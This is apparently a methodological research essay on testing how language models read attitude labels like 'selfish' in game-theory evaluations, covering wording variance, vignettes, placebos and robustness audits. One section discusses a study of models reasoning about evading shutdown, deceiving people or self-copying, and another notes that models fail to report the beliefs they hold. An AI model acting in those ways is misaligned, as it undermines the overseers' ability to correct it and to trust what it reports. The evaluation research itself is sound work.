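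Most games aren't like this, so we have to rely on the aim the model states, which may not determine how it plays. Huynh and colleagues asked the models, in separate conversations, whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would pay more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the level of risk. Yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk, though a very cautious player might do this too. Even when the researcher supplies an aim, the model may not follow it. With neutral wording and no risk, Claude contributed 18.0 units and Grok 39.8. After the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude contributed 0.3 units and Grok still contributed 36.7.

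*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a May 2026 study, examined the internal activations of three open models to find where such failures arise. In one game, the models repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to estimate this probability from a model's activations, and also asked the model for its own estimate. Across five tasks in three games, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four. The researchers call this an observation-belief gap because the models had picked up information that they didn't report.

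The models also made poor use of what they had inferred about their opponents, which the study calls a belief-action gap. Always choosing the best reply to the belief the probe found would have earned them more in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, this rule would have achieved 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true probabilities. The models' moves also fell short of the best reply to their own stated beliefs. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed their moves a lot but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

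The prompt stated the aim, so an unusual reading of it is an unlikely explanation. The study measured beliefs about opponents and hidden facts, not aims, but a model that doesn't act on its stated belief may not act on its stated aim either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' self-reported personality and their behavior. The problem may be smaller in strategy generation, where models have room to plan. The open models had to answer with a single letter, and the newer GPT-5.4 Mini largely closed the belief-action gap in games with two actions, though the gap returned in games with three.

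Asking a model to state its aim can also change its strategy. Once it has written "my own points", it has an explicit objective in its context, so the test no longer measures what it would have done with the label alone. We could ask in a separate conversation, but the model might interpret the label differently there. Some aims are also too easy to achieve. A model that takes "selfish" to mean "never contribute" needs only one line of code to reach a regret of 0. We should ask for an aim that describes an outcome, such as units earned, rather than a way of playing.

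### One model reads and another writes

Splitting the work between two models avoids having to trust a model's account of its own aim. The reader gets the rules and the label, and writes one sentence about what the strategy should achieve. The strategist gets the rules and that sentence, never sees the label, and writes the strategy. Two models can fill these roles in four combinations, whose strategies all play the same fixed opponents. Suppose they earn the following average points per round in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (the numbers are invented):

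| | Strategist A | Strategist B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A** | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| **Reader B** | 1.6 | 1.5 |

When each model both reads the label and writes the strategy, A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.5. Replacing A with B as the reader lowers the score by 1.4 points, whichever model writes the strategy. Replacing A with B as the strategist lowers it by only 0.1, whichever model reads the label. Model B is therefore almost as good a strategist as A, and most of the gap comes from how B interpreted the label.

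Real results may not add up so neatly. Suppose B scored 2.3 instead of 1.5 when it did both jobs. Using B as the reader would then cost 1.4 points with strategist A but only 0.6 with strategist B. The difference between these two costs is the interaction:

$$(3.0-1.6)-(2.9-2.3)=0.8$$

An interaction means that the value of a reading depends on which model carries it out. For example, B may write instructions that only B understands well, or B may be especially good at the kind of aim it tends to choose. In that case, no single number describes how much of the gap comes from reading, and it's better to report all four scores.

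*DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found what looks like such an interaction. A smaller model carried out plans written by larger ones and succeeded more often with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (57.8%) than with plans from the generally stronger Claude Opus 4.5 (54.2% to 56.0%). One explanation the paper offers is that Opus's plans depended on reasoning that the smaller model couldn't do, while Sonnet's spelled out more of the steps.

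No experiment yet seems to have varied the model that reads an attitude label separately from the model that chooses the strategy. The nearest test in a game comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), which had models from several providers play the board game Risk against the clock. The providers' complete systems differed considerably in how well they played. For another 32 games, Gemini, GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi only made the plans, and the same cheap Gemini Flash model executed all of them. The differences shrank so much that chance alone would produce gaps at least as large about 82% of the time. Most of the original differences had therefore come from something other than planning. But 32 games can't rule out moderate differences, and the executor may have been too weak to carry out the better plans well. With only one executor, the experiment also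 couldn't show whether the differences between planners depend on which model executes the plans.

*PEAR* (2025) varied which model planned and which executed the plan, in tasks that required models to use tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weak model even then, lowered scores more as the planner than as the executor. Systems scored about 30% when it planned for itself or for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about 50% when it executed plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An early mistake about what to do is hard to repair later, and the same could be true of a misread label.

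Our test has to separate understanding from planning, which is harder than separating planning from execution, as these studies do. A reader who writes "build up trust and betray it at the end" has already done much of the strategist's planning. The reader should therefore name only the quantity to maximise, and a researcher should check the sentences for strategic advice. The test also assumes that the sentence captures everything the reader understood and that every strategist understands it the same way. *Latent-DARM* (2026) shows how the first assumption can fail. It paired two kinds of language model as planner and executor, and swapped one at a time to locate the failures. When the planner passed on its plan as text, most failures came from the planner's side, and the paper attributes much of the problem to the conversion into text.

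A simple check on the procedure is to compare two strategies from Model A. It writes one directly from the label. For the other, it acts first as the reader and then, in a new conversation, as the strategist. If the two strategies play differently, splitting the task has changed the result, and the four scores can't fully explain the original gap.

### Rating the same strategies

Survey researchers have the same problem with people. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

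This is an example of differential item functioning, which means that people at the same actual level answer a question differently. The term comes from educational testing, where it applies to a question if equally able students have unequal chances of answering correctly. A test without this problem has measurement invariance, which means it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, calls invariance a necessary condition for comparing populations.

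There are also weaker forms of invariance. Suppose that a rating $y$ depends on the actual level $\eta$ as follows:

$$y = \nu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Metric invariance requires only $\lambda$, the effect of the actual level on the rating, to be the same in all groups. The baseline $\nu$ and the random error $\varepsilon$ may differ. If one language model rates every strategy a point more selfish than another model does, we can still compare the difference between each model's ratings of two strategies, but not the ratings themselves. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute between cross-cultural researchers who find the strict version of invariance excessive for comparisons and those who have shown that ignoring it distorts results.

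King and colleagues measured the differences directly, using anchoring vignettes. Their respondents also rated five fictional people without clean drinking water, including Alison, whose candidate is about to win an election on the issue, and Moses, who cannot vote and suffers in silence. Everyone rated the same five people, so differences between the ratings had to come from how respondents used the scale. If a respondent's ratings of $J$ vignettes are $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_J$, their answer $y$ about themselves becomes

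$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < z_1\\ 2 & \text{if } y = z_1\\ 3 & \text{if } z_1 < y < z_2\\ \ \vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y > z_J \end{cases}$$

This correction reversed the result, and the Mexicans now had more say than the Chinese. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses.

For attitude labels, fixed strategies can take the place of the fictional people. Suppose three models rate how selfish some strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are, from 1 to 7 (again with invented numbers):

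| Strategy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Always defect | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| The strategy the model wrote for "selfish" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three models rate their own strategy 5. But A places its strategy between the patient strategy and constant defection, while B rates its own as selfish as the patient one. The corrected values are 5 for A and 4 for B, so B's idea of a selfish strategy is milder than the raw ratings indicate.

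Model C rates the patient strategy as more selfish than constant defection, perhaps because it takes "selfish" to mean earning many points. King and colleagues' correction can't deal with this because it assumes that all respondents perceive the vignettes in the same order, apart from random error, and treats reversed vignettes as ties. It corrects for differences in how people use the answer scale, but not in how they understand the question. For our purpose, the reversal is the most interesting result in the table because it reveals a different reading of the label, so the set should include strategies that plausible readings would rank differently.

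Nobody seems to have used anchoring vignettes with language models yet. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did something similar in *Rating the Raters*, where nine models rated the same social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They used a Rasch model, a standard tool in psychological testing, which puts comments, questions and raters on one scale:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

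The left side describes how likely a rater is to choose answer $k$ over the next milder answer. It depends on how hateful the comment is ($\theta$), how extreme the question is ($\delta$), how high the rater's bar for hatefulness is ($\alpha$) and how big the step to answer $k$ is ($\tau_k$). In a test of attitude labels, $\theta$ would be the selfishness of a strategy and $\alpha$ would be how selfish a strategy must be before a model calls it selfish. Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted an extra term for each combination of model and question. A similar term for each combination of model and strategy could detect cases like model C.

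The language models ranked the comments much as people did (correlation 0.92), but they differed in how bad a comment had to be before they called it hateful. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to set a higher threshold (correlation 0.52). If the same were true of "selfish", how a model interprets the word would vary with its capability, and comparing a strong model with a weak one would be especially misleading.

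Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their ratings make sense. For a question about violence, the models agreed well with each other, yet a stronger answer didn't always require a more hateful comment. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found a more basic problem in 56 models. On personality and risk tests, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question, explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

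Vignettes would remove a constant tendency to give high ratings, but if a model rates everything a 6, its ratings don't show whether it can distinguish the strategies. We could also ask the model to rate how considerate each strategy is. A model that rates the same strategies as both very selfish and very considerate is probably responding to the scale more than to the strategies.

The method also assumes that a model applies the same idea of selfishness when judging strategies as when writing one. Survey researchers call this response consistency, and it often fails in people. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested it with older adults in eight African and Asian countries, along with the assumption that everyone perceives the vignettes alike. Neither assumption held between countries. We can check consistency in a language model by asking for a selfish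 strategy in one conversation, then asking the same model in another which attitude the strategy expresses. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) ran this kind of round trip with words such as "likely" and the probabilities they stand for. Most models were coherent, but for a few the match between words and numbers was no better than chance.

It would be circular to discard the strategies on which the models disagree and use the rest as anchors, since we would be assuming agreement in order to measure disagreement. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) had the same problem when choosing anchors among 315 prompts in ten languages. It tested its procedure on simulated data in which the researchers had decided which prompts were comparable. We could do the same with simulated raters whose readings of "selfish" we know.

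### Adjectives that mean nothing

A model's strategy may change when the prompt names an attitude simply because the prompt has an extra word. To measure this, we can put a placebo where the label would go and ask for a "turquoise" strategy, or use an invented word such as "brelic". Here is what two models might do in a public goods game (the numbers are invented):

| Adjective in the prompt | Model A contributes | Model B contributes |
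|---|---|---|
| None | 70% of the time | 70% of the time |
| "Turquoise" | 67% | 58% |
| "Selfish" | 30% | 55% |

The placebo shows that B contributes less whenever the prompt contains an adjective, and that the meaning of "selfish" adds little. Without the placebo, we would probably conclude that B interprets "selfish" mildly. Perhaps any request for a special kind of strategy leads B to write more complicated rules, which defect more often.

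Such effects are plausible. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate how opinions spread through a population, and compared the results with standard mathematical models. Even changes in whitespace affected the simulations. The language models they used are old by now, but *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) reports that replacing "drastically" with "dramatically" could make a model do nothing where it had previously acted. The same model also treated several words of different strength alike, so a change of wording can also have too little effect.

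It is hard to find a placebo adjective that carries no relevant meaning. "Green" would be a poor choice for a game about harvesting a forest, and an invented word may sound harsh or friendly. Telling the model to write a strategy that clearly fits the named mindset, as the 2026 template does, also pushes it to invent a meaning. For example, it might treat turquoise as a calm colour and write a forgiving strategy. Researchers should use several placebos, check the strategy descriptions for invented meanings, and run the prompt without an adjective several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

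Subtracting the placebo's effect from the label's would also be a mistake. In the example, this would leave 3 percentage points for model B, but that figure would measure the effect of the label's meaning only if "turquoise" and "selfish" had the same effect apart from their meaning. A model that has to guess what "turquoise" means here may behave more erratically than one that gets a familiar word. The placebo is more useful as a comparison. If "selfish" changes play no more than "turquoise" does, the score for that label is poor evidence of how well the model can be selfish. If it changes play much more, the model has responded to the word's meaning, though possibly not the meaning the researcher intended.

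## How many wordings to test and what to report

Willis, Zhao and colleagues had 512 selfish strategies per model and game in both versions of their study. They used one attitude word in the prompts for the February 2026 version and four for the May version. We learn much more from the second set about how models compare when users ask for selfish play.

Suppose we compare two schools by giving 512 pupils at each the same maths question. We learn almost exactly how each school does on that question, but if one school happened to teach the topic last week, testing more pupils won't correct for it. We need to ask more questions. For the same reason, a game test with attitude labels needs to use more words.

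### The variance of a comparison

Let $s_{mwi}$ be the score of the $i$-th strategy that model $m$ wrote for word $w$. We can split it into four parts:

$$s_{mwi} = a_m + b_w + g_{mw} + e_{mwi}$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's average level across all the words that could stand for the attitude, and $b_w$ is the effect a word has on every model. The term $g_{mw}$ is the wording-by-model interaction, and $e_{mwi}$ is noise, the variation between strategies the same model writes for the same word.

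Now let two models each write $n$ strategies for each of the same $W$ words. When we subtract one model's average from the other's, $b_w$ cancels because both models got the same words. The interaction doesn't cancel, but it averages out over the $W$ words, while the noise averages out over all $Wn$ strategies. Both models contribute these two errors, so the variance of the difference is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_g^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Wn}\right),$$

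where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the interaction and the noise. Generating more strategies per word reduces only the second term.

As an illustration, take scores between 0 and 1, an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.30:

| Words | Strategies per word | Strategies per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
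| 1 | 512 | 512 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 128 | 512 | 0.073 |
| 16 | 8 | 128 | 0.052 |
| 16 | 32 | 512 | 0.040 |

Testing 16 words with 8 strategies per word gives a more precise comparison than testing 4 words with 128 strategies per word, and uses a quarter as many strategies in total. With only one word, the standard error would still be 0.141 even if each model wrote a million strategies.

Researchers who ignore the interaction would calculate a standard error of 0.019 for the design with one word, less than a seventh of the correct value. They could then report a difference of 0.10 as overwhelming evidence when a different word might well have reversed it. The standard error of 0.019 is correct for the narrower claim that one model scores higher when a user types that word.

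Under the formula, the best design for a fixed number of strategies is one strategy per word. But then we couldn't tell how large the interaction is, because with one observation per combination we can't separate it from the noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, leaves the most detailed interaction out of its analysis for this reason.

New words also take effort, because someone has to choose and check them. If adding a word costs as much as generating $K$ strategies from each model, the most economical number of strategies per word is

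$$n = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_g}\sqrt{K}.$$

With the numbers above and $K=10$, the most efficient number of strategies per word is nine or ten. Writing 128 per word would be efficient only if each word required about 1,800 times the resources of a strategy.

However many words we use, $a_m$ still combines the model's skill with its reading of the whole family of words.

### Four words are still few

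A simple way to analyse such a test is to subtract one model's average from the other's for each word and treat these differences as the data. The standard error of the mean difference is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the number of words, and it includes both the interaction and the noise.

In the May results for the collective risk dilemma, the distance between a word's strategies and the Collective family was larger for GPT-5.4 Mini than for Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.02 for "individualistic", 0.81 for "self-interested" and 1.34 for "selfish". For "opportunistic", it was smaller by 0.29. On average, GPT separates the two attitudes by 0.72 more than Claude does. The four differences have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standard error is 0.35. With only four words, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from −0.41 to 1.85.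 This interval includes zero, so we can't rule out that Claude separates the attitudes just as much across the wider range of such words.

Each distance comes from 128 strategies, so sampling would typically change it by less than 0.1. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which words were tested. If the average and spread stayed the same, seven words would have been enough to rule out zero.

Four words also provide little information about the size of the interaction. Suppose two models and four words give an estimate of 0.10 for its standard deviation. Even without noise, the true value could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.37. With sixteen words, the range would be 0.07 to 0.15.

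### Treating words as a random sample

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains this mistake with a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Two researchers want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better, when in fact there is no difference. Each tests many people on a few nouns and verbs. One happens to select easy nouns and finds a significant advantage for nouns. The other happens to select easy verbs and finds the opposite. Both results would hold up with new participants but not with new words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researchers treat their words as if any others would have had the same effect.

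Ball and colleagues found that tests of GPT-4, now an old model, were open to the same mistake. They asked it 500 times how often "mango" appears in a list of 15 items, with a new list each time. It answered correctly 61.2% of the time, with a usual margin of error of about 4 points. Putting the list before the question instead of after it raised its accuracy to 88.6%.

The remedy is to treat a test's wording as a sample from all the wordings it could have had. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three common prompt styles this way. Its argument depends on whether prompts, including their interactions with the models, account for much of the variation in scores, not on how those three styles performed.

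*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. "Opportunistic" and "individualistic" may not meet this requirement, because they can mean different ways of playing. Which words belong in the population depends on the claim. If the claim is about one aim, such as earning as many points as possible, the population should contain only phrases for that aim. If the claim is about what selfish users get, the population should contain whatever those users type, and a researcher should draw common phrases more often than rare ones.

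### How much wording matters in practice

The best number of words depends on the size of the interaction, which varies a lot between tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, applied the same four-part model to a creativity test. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers per combination. The variation had these sources:

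| Source | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Noise | 11% | 34% |

If the researchers had used one prompt with 100 answers per model, the interaction would have added over 100 times as much variance to a comparison of originality as the noise would have. However, some of the prompts differed by much more than a synonym. One described a creative character and another included an example answer, so the shares for attitude labels could be smaller.

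Wording can also matter very little. Messing found that everything related to the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. On a safety test in which language models judged other models' answers, the wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. The effect of rewording therefore depended on the judge, and a researcher who checked only the average score would have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

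Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where most of the variance comes from. In the safety test and in a task about political views, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In simulations, the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew, because they narrowed while the error from the prompt stayed the same.

Multi-prompt evaluation became popular after *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with up to hundreds of paraphrases per task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a word puzzle lowered the accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 percentage points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

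For 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, they found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders, with a negative Kendall's tau. Because 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, at least one pair is likely to disagree this much even if most pairs agree. But agreement across all paraphrases was also weak for the ten tasks about letters and words.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A new prompt can change the form of a model's answers, and programs that look for one form can miss correct answers in another. On one science test with the usual scoring, the rankings of four open models under 12 prompts had an average correlation of 0.30. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the correlation rose to 0.92. Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only exact matches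 on many of their tasks, so their results may partly reflect the same problem.

Better scoring helps less with attitude labels, because different labels can imply different strategies. The warning still applies to programs that extract a model's move from its answer. One study, for example, recorded Kimi K2's empty answers as defections.

Differences in how models interpret an instruction can also be visible in their output. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares the scores that six models gave in response to 58 prompts. The choice of model usually affected accuracy more than the choice of prompt did. DeepSeek R1 gave 7,427 fractional scores and Llama 4 Scout gave four, apparently because the two models interpreted the permitted scores differently.

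### The average, the best and the rank

Once we have results for several words, how to combine them depends on the question. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest the average for developers who want to know how robust a model is, and the maximum for those who will build one fixed prompt into a product. They also propose a combined score that rewards a high maximum and penalises a large gap to the average:

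$$\text{combined} = \text{maximum}\times\big(1-(\text{maximum}-\text{average})\big)$$

In a rhyming task, the model Falcon-Instruct scored 0.74 with its best prompt and 0.17 on average across prompts, for a combined score of 0.32. The model could do the task fairly well, but someone who wrote their own prompt would usually have gotten poor results.

For attitude labels, the average describes what users get if they choose among the words as the researcher did. The maximum comes closer to capability, because it shows what a model can do when a word happens to lead it to the aim we score. But the maximum is biased upwards. If all sixteen words in our example were equally good and each had 8 strategies, the top-scoring word would appear about 0.19 better than it is, by luck. Researchers should therefore select the best word with one set of strategies and measure it with another, much as Mizrahi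 and colleagues recommend.

Rankings need a measure of uncertainty as well. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives each model a range of ranks instead of a single one, and analyses results from 15 models with 100 prompts per subject. With attitude labels, we could repeatedly draw $W$ words from our list with replacement and rank the models each time. If a model comes first in 60% of these draws and third in the rest, the table should show that spread rather than list the model only as first.

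### Robustness audits

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues published *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, which called on researchers to test their simulations with alternative designs and wordings before drawing conclusions from them. One example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, in which the prompt described a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. Ye, Cao and colleagues wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In October, they published more detailed results in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*.

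When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98% of rounds if the prompt described the character in a paragraph and in 23% if it used a list. The next table shows the change in cooperation compared with the paragraph, in percentage points, with 30 runs per condition:

| Model | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 |
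| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 |

Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had smaller effects. The largest was 14 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it could have been due to chance. Only GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant change in cooperation, of up to 6 points. Replacing the standard description of the game with moral language about fairness and exploitation raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points.

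Ye and colleagues consider the three formats equivalent, but their wording differs. The paragraph mentions being competitive only at the end of a sentence about adjusting the strategy, while the list and the table both make it a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". "Competitive" is an attitude label, and a model that gives it more weight might try to beat its opponent instead of earning points. This could explain why Gemini's cooperation fell equally with the list and the table. However, the table labels the payoff "Goal" and competitiveness "Style", and GPT-5.2 might have used those labels to judge which mattered more. A test that changed only the layout would show whether layout or wording caused these differences.

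The effect of a wording also depended on the opponent. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed programs, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Two copies can provoke each other, so a small change in one player's behaviour can grow over the rounds. But switching from the paragraph to the table changed cooperation by 59 points against the programs and 1 point against a copy. Testing against fixed opponents can therefore understate or exaggerate how much wording matters in a population of language models.

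One result suggests that the prompts for the two settings differed in more than the opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the paragraph. Given the payoffs, a gap that large is possible only if it defected in essentially every round with the table, including the first. Yet when it played a copy of itself with the same table, it cooperated in 97% of rounds. In the first round, a model has no history it could use to tell the two opponents apart.

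The program also recorded a defection whenever it couldn't find a valid move after one retry. We would need the number of these defections for each format to rule out that they contributed to the differences between formats.

Ye and colleagues propose an audit that starts with a precise claim. The researcher lists the alternatives to test and explains whether each is part of the claim or an arbitrary detail of the setup. The researcher decides in advance how much the result may change before the claim fails, and finally classifies the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the setup, or undecided.

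The choice between "selfish" and "self-interested" as an attitude label is an arbitrary detail if the claim is about skill at earning points, but the wording is part of the claim if it is about users who type "selfish".

### Showing every defensible choice

Ye and colleagues compare their audits with specification curve analysis, a method social scientists already use. A researcher lists every defensible way to do an analysis, runs all of them, and plots the results from smallest to largest. Marks below the curve show which choices led to each result.

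Suppose we compare two models with four words for selfishness, three descriptions of the game, two measures of success (own points and lead) and two ways of handling invalid answers. That makes $4\times3\times2\times2=48$ comparisons. The curve might show that Model A is ahead in 40 of them, and the marks might show that all eight exceptions come from the word "opportunistic". An average over the 48 would hide this pattern, and a paper that reported only one comparison might not reveal that there were exceptions.

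We can't read 40 in 48 as the probability that Model A is better, because the comparisons share words and strategies and so aren't independent. The proportion also depends on what we put on the list. Adding six more descriptions of the game would give the wording of the game more influence without adding any attitude labels. A specification curve works best alongside an analysis that treats the words as a sample.

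### A framing check on OLMo-3

Such checks can easily mislead, as an October 2026 study of a different kind of test shows. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, taken from successive stages of its training. The prompts test whether a model reasons about evading shutdown, deceiving people or copying itself. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The share of answers scoring at least 0.5 rose from 25% before reinforcement learning to 46% early in it, then fell to 12% in the final version.

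Some prompts used openly harmful language, so the researchers tested whether wording could explain this pattern. They labelled every prompt by whether it sounded harmful, whether it served a good cause and whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together, these labels and their combinations explained an average of 15% of the variation in scores within a version.

Harmful wording alone therefore explained less than 15%. The labels and their combinations make seven predictors, which would explain about 9% of the variation between 76 prompts even if assigned at random. After the standard correction for this, about 6% remains.

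More importantly, we can't tell from a share of this kind whether wording caused the trend. All versions got the same prompts, so any effect that harmful language has on all of them equally cancels when we compare them, just as $b_w$ does in the formula. Wording could create a trend only by affecting some versions more than others (an interaction). The estimated effect of harmful language did vary between versions, but in no consistent direction. For the versions in the paper's summary, it stayed between about −0.03 and 0.005, while the average score fell by 0.079 between the first version and the last. This comparison is better evidence against the wording explanation than the 15%.

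Alparslan and colleagues also removed from the scores the patterns that a simple classifier could use to recognise harmful prompts. The fall of 0.079 stayed exactly the same, and they took this as support for their conclusion. But removing patterns from a table of scores would normally change its averages at least a little. If the procedure subtracted the averages first and restored them afterwards, the fall could not have changed, whatever part wording played in it. Rewriting each of the 76 prompts in neutral language and repeating the test would be more convincing.

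### Choosing the words in advance

A sceptic could object that there is no end to possible wordings, and that each new one is another chance to find a different result. Researchers could also pick the words that suit them. In our example, suppose two models are equally good and a researcher tests sixteen words with 512 strategies each. The word most favourable to Model A would give it a lead of about 0.25 on average, and the lead would look extremely significant to anyone who saw only the result for that word. Messing cites a study of texts labelled by language models in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse 68% of the significant effects.

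Sixteen wordings can be enough to test, however many are possible, if the researcher draws them fairly from a sensible list. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people can be informative about a country of any size, because its precision depends on how many people it samples and how it selects them. For example, a researcher could ask a hundred users how they would tell an assistant to put their interests first, then draw sixteen of their phrases at random. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test with another random sixteen.

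To prevent hand-picking, researchers should publish the list, the method for drawing from it and the criterion for success before they generate any strategies. They might decide, for instance, to call one model better only if it leads by at least 0.05 on average and the confidence interval excludes zero. They should also set the rule for excluding words in advance, because dropping words after seeing that they give different results makes the interaction look smaller than it is. Dropping "collective" because it failed the synonym test in the common pool game would have this effect.

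The criterion should account for the direction of an effect. Ju and colleagues measured a simulation's sensitivity to wording by calculating how far the output under each of two wordings was from that of a standard mathematical model, then comparing the two distances. If one wording made the players too cooperative and the other made them too hostile by the same amount, the distances would be equal and the measured sensitivity would be zero.

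Testing more words doesn't have to take more work, since a test of sixteen words can use fewer strategies than a test of one. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test every detail of a setup, so they suggest focusing on the details most likely to affect the claim and stating which ones remain untested.

### What to report

With the following information, readers can judge for themselves how far a comparison depends on its attitude labels:

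- the full prompts for every condition, including the text around the label and any differences between settings
- the reason for choosing each word, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing results
- the results for each word and model, with the number of strategies behind them
- the estimated size of the wording-by-model interaction, with its uncertainty
- how often the ranking of the models changes when the words change
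- the number of refusals and invalid answers for each word and model, and how the analysis handled them
- whether the claim concerns strategic capability or what users get from vague instructions
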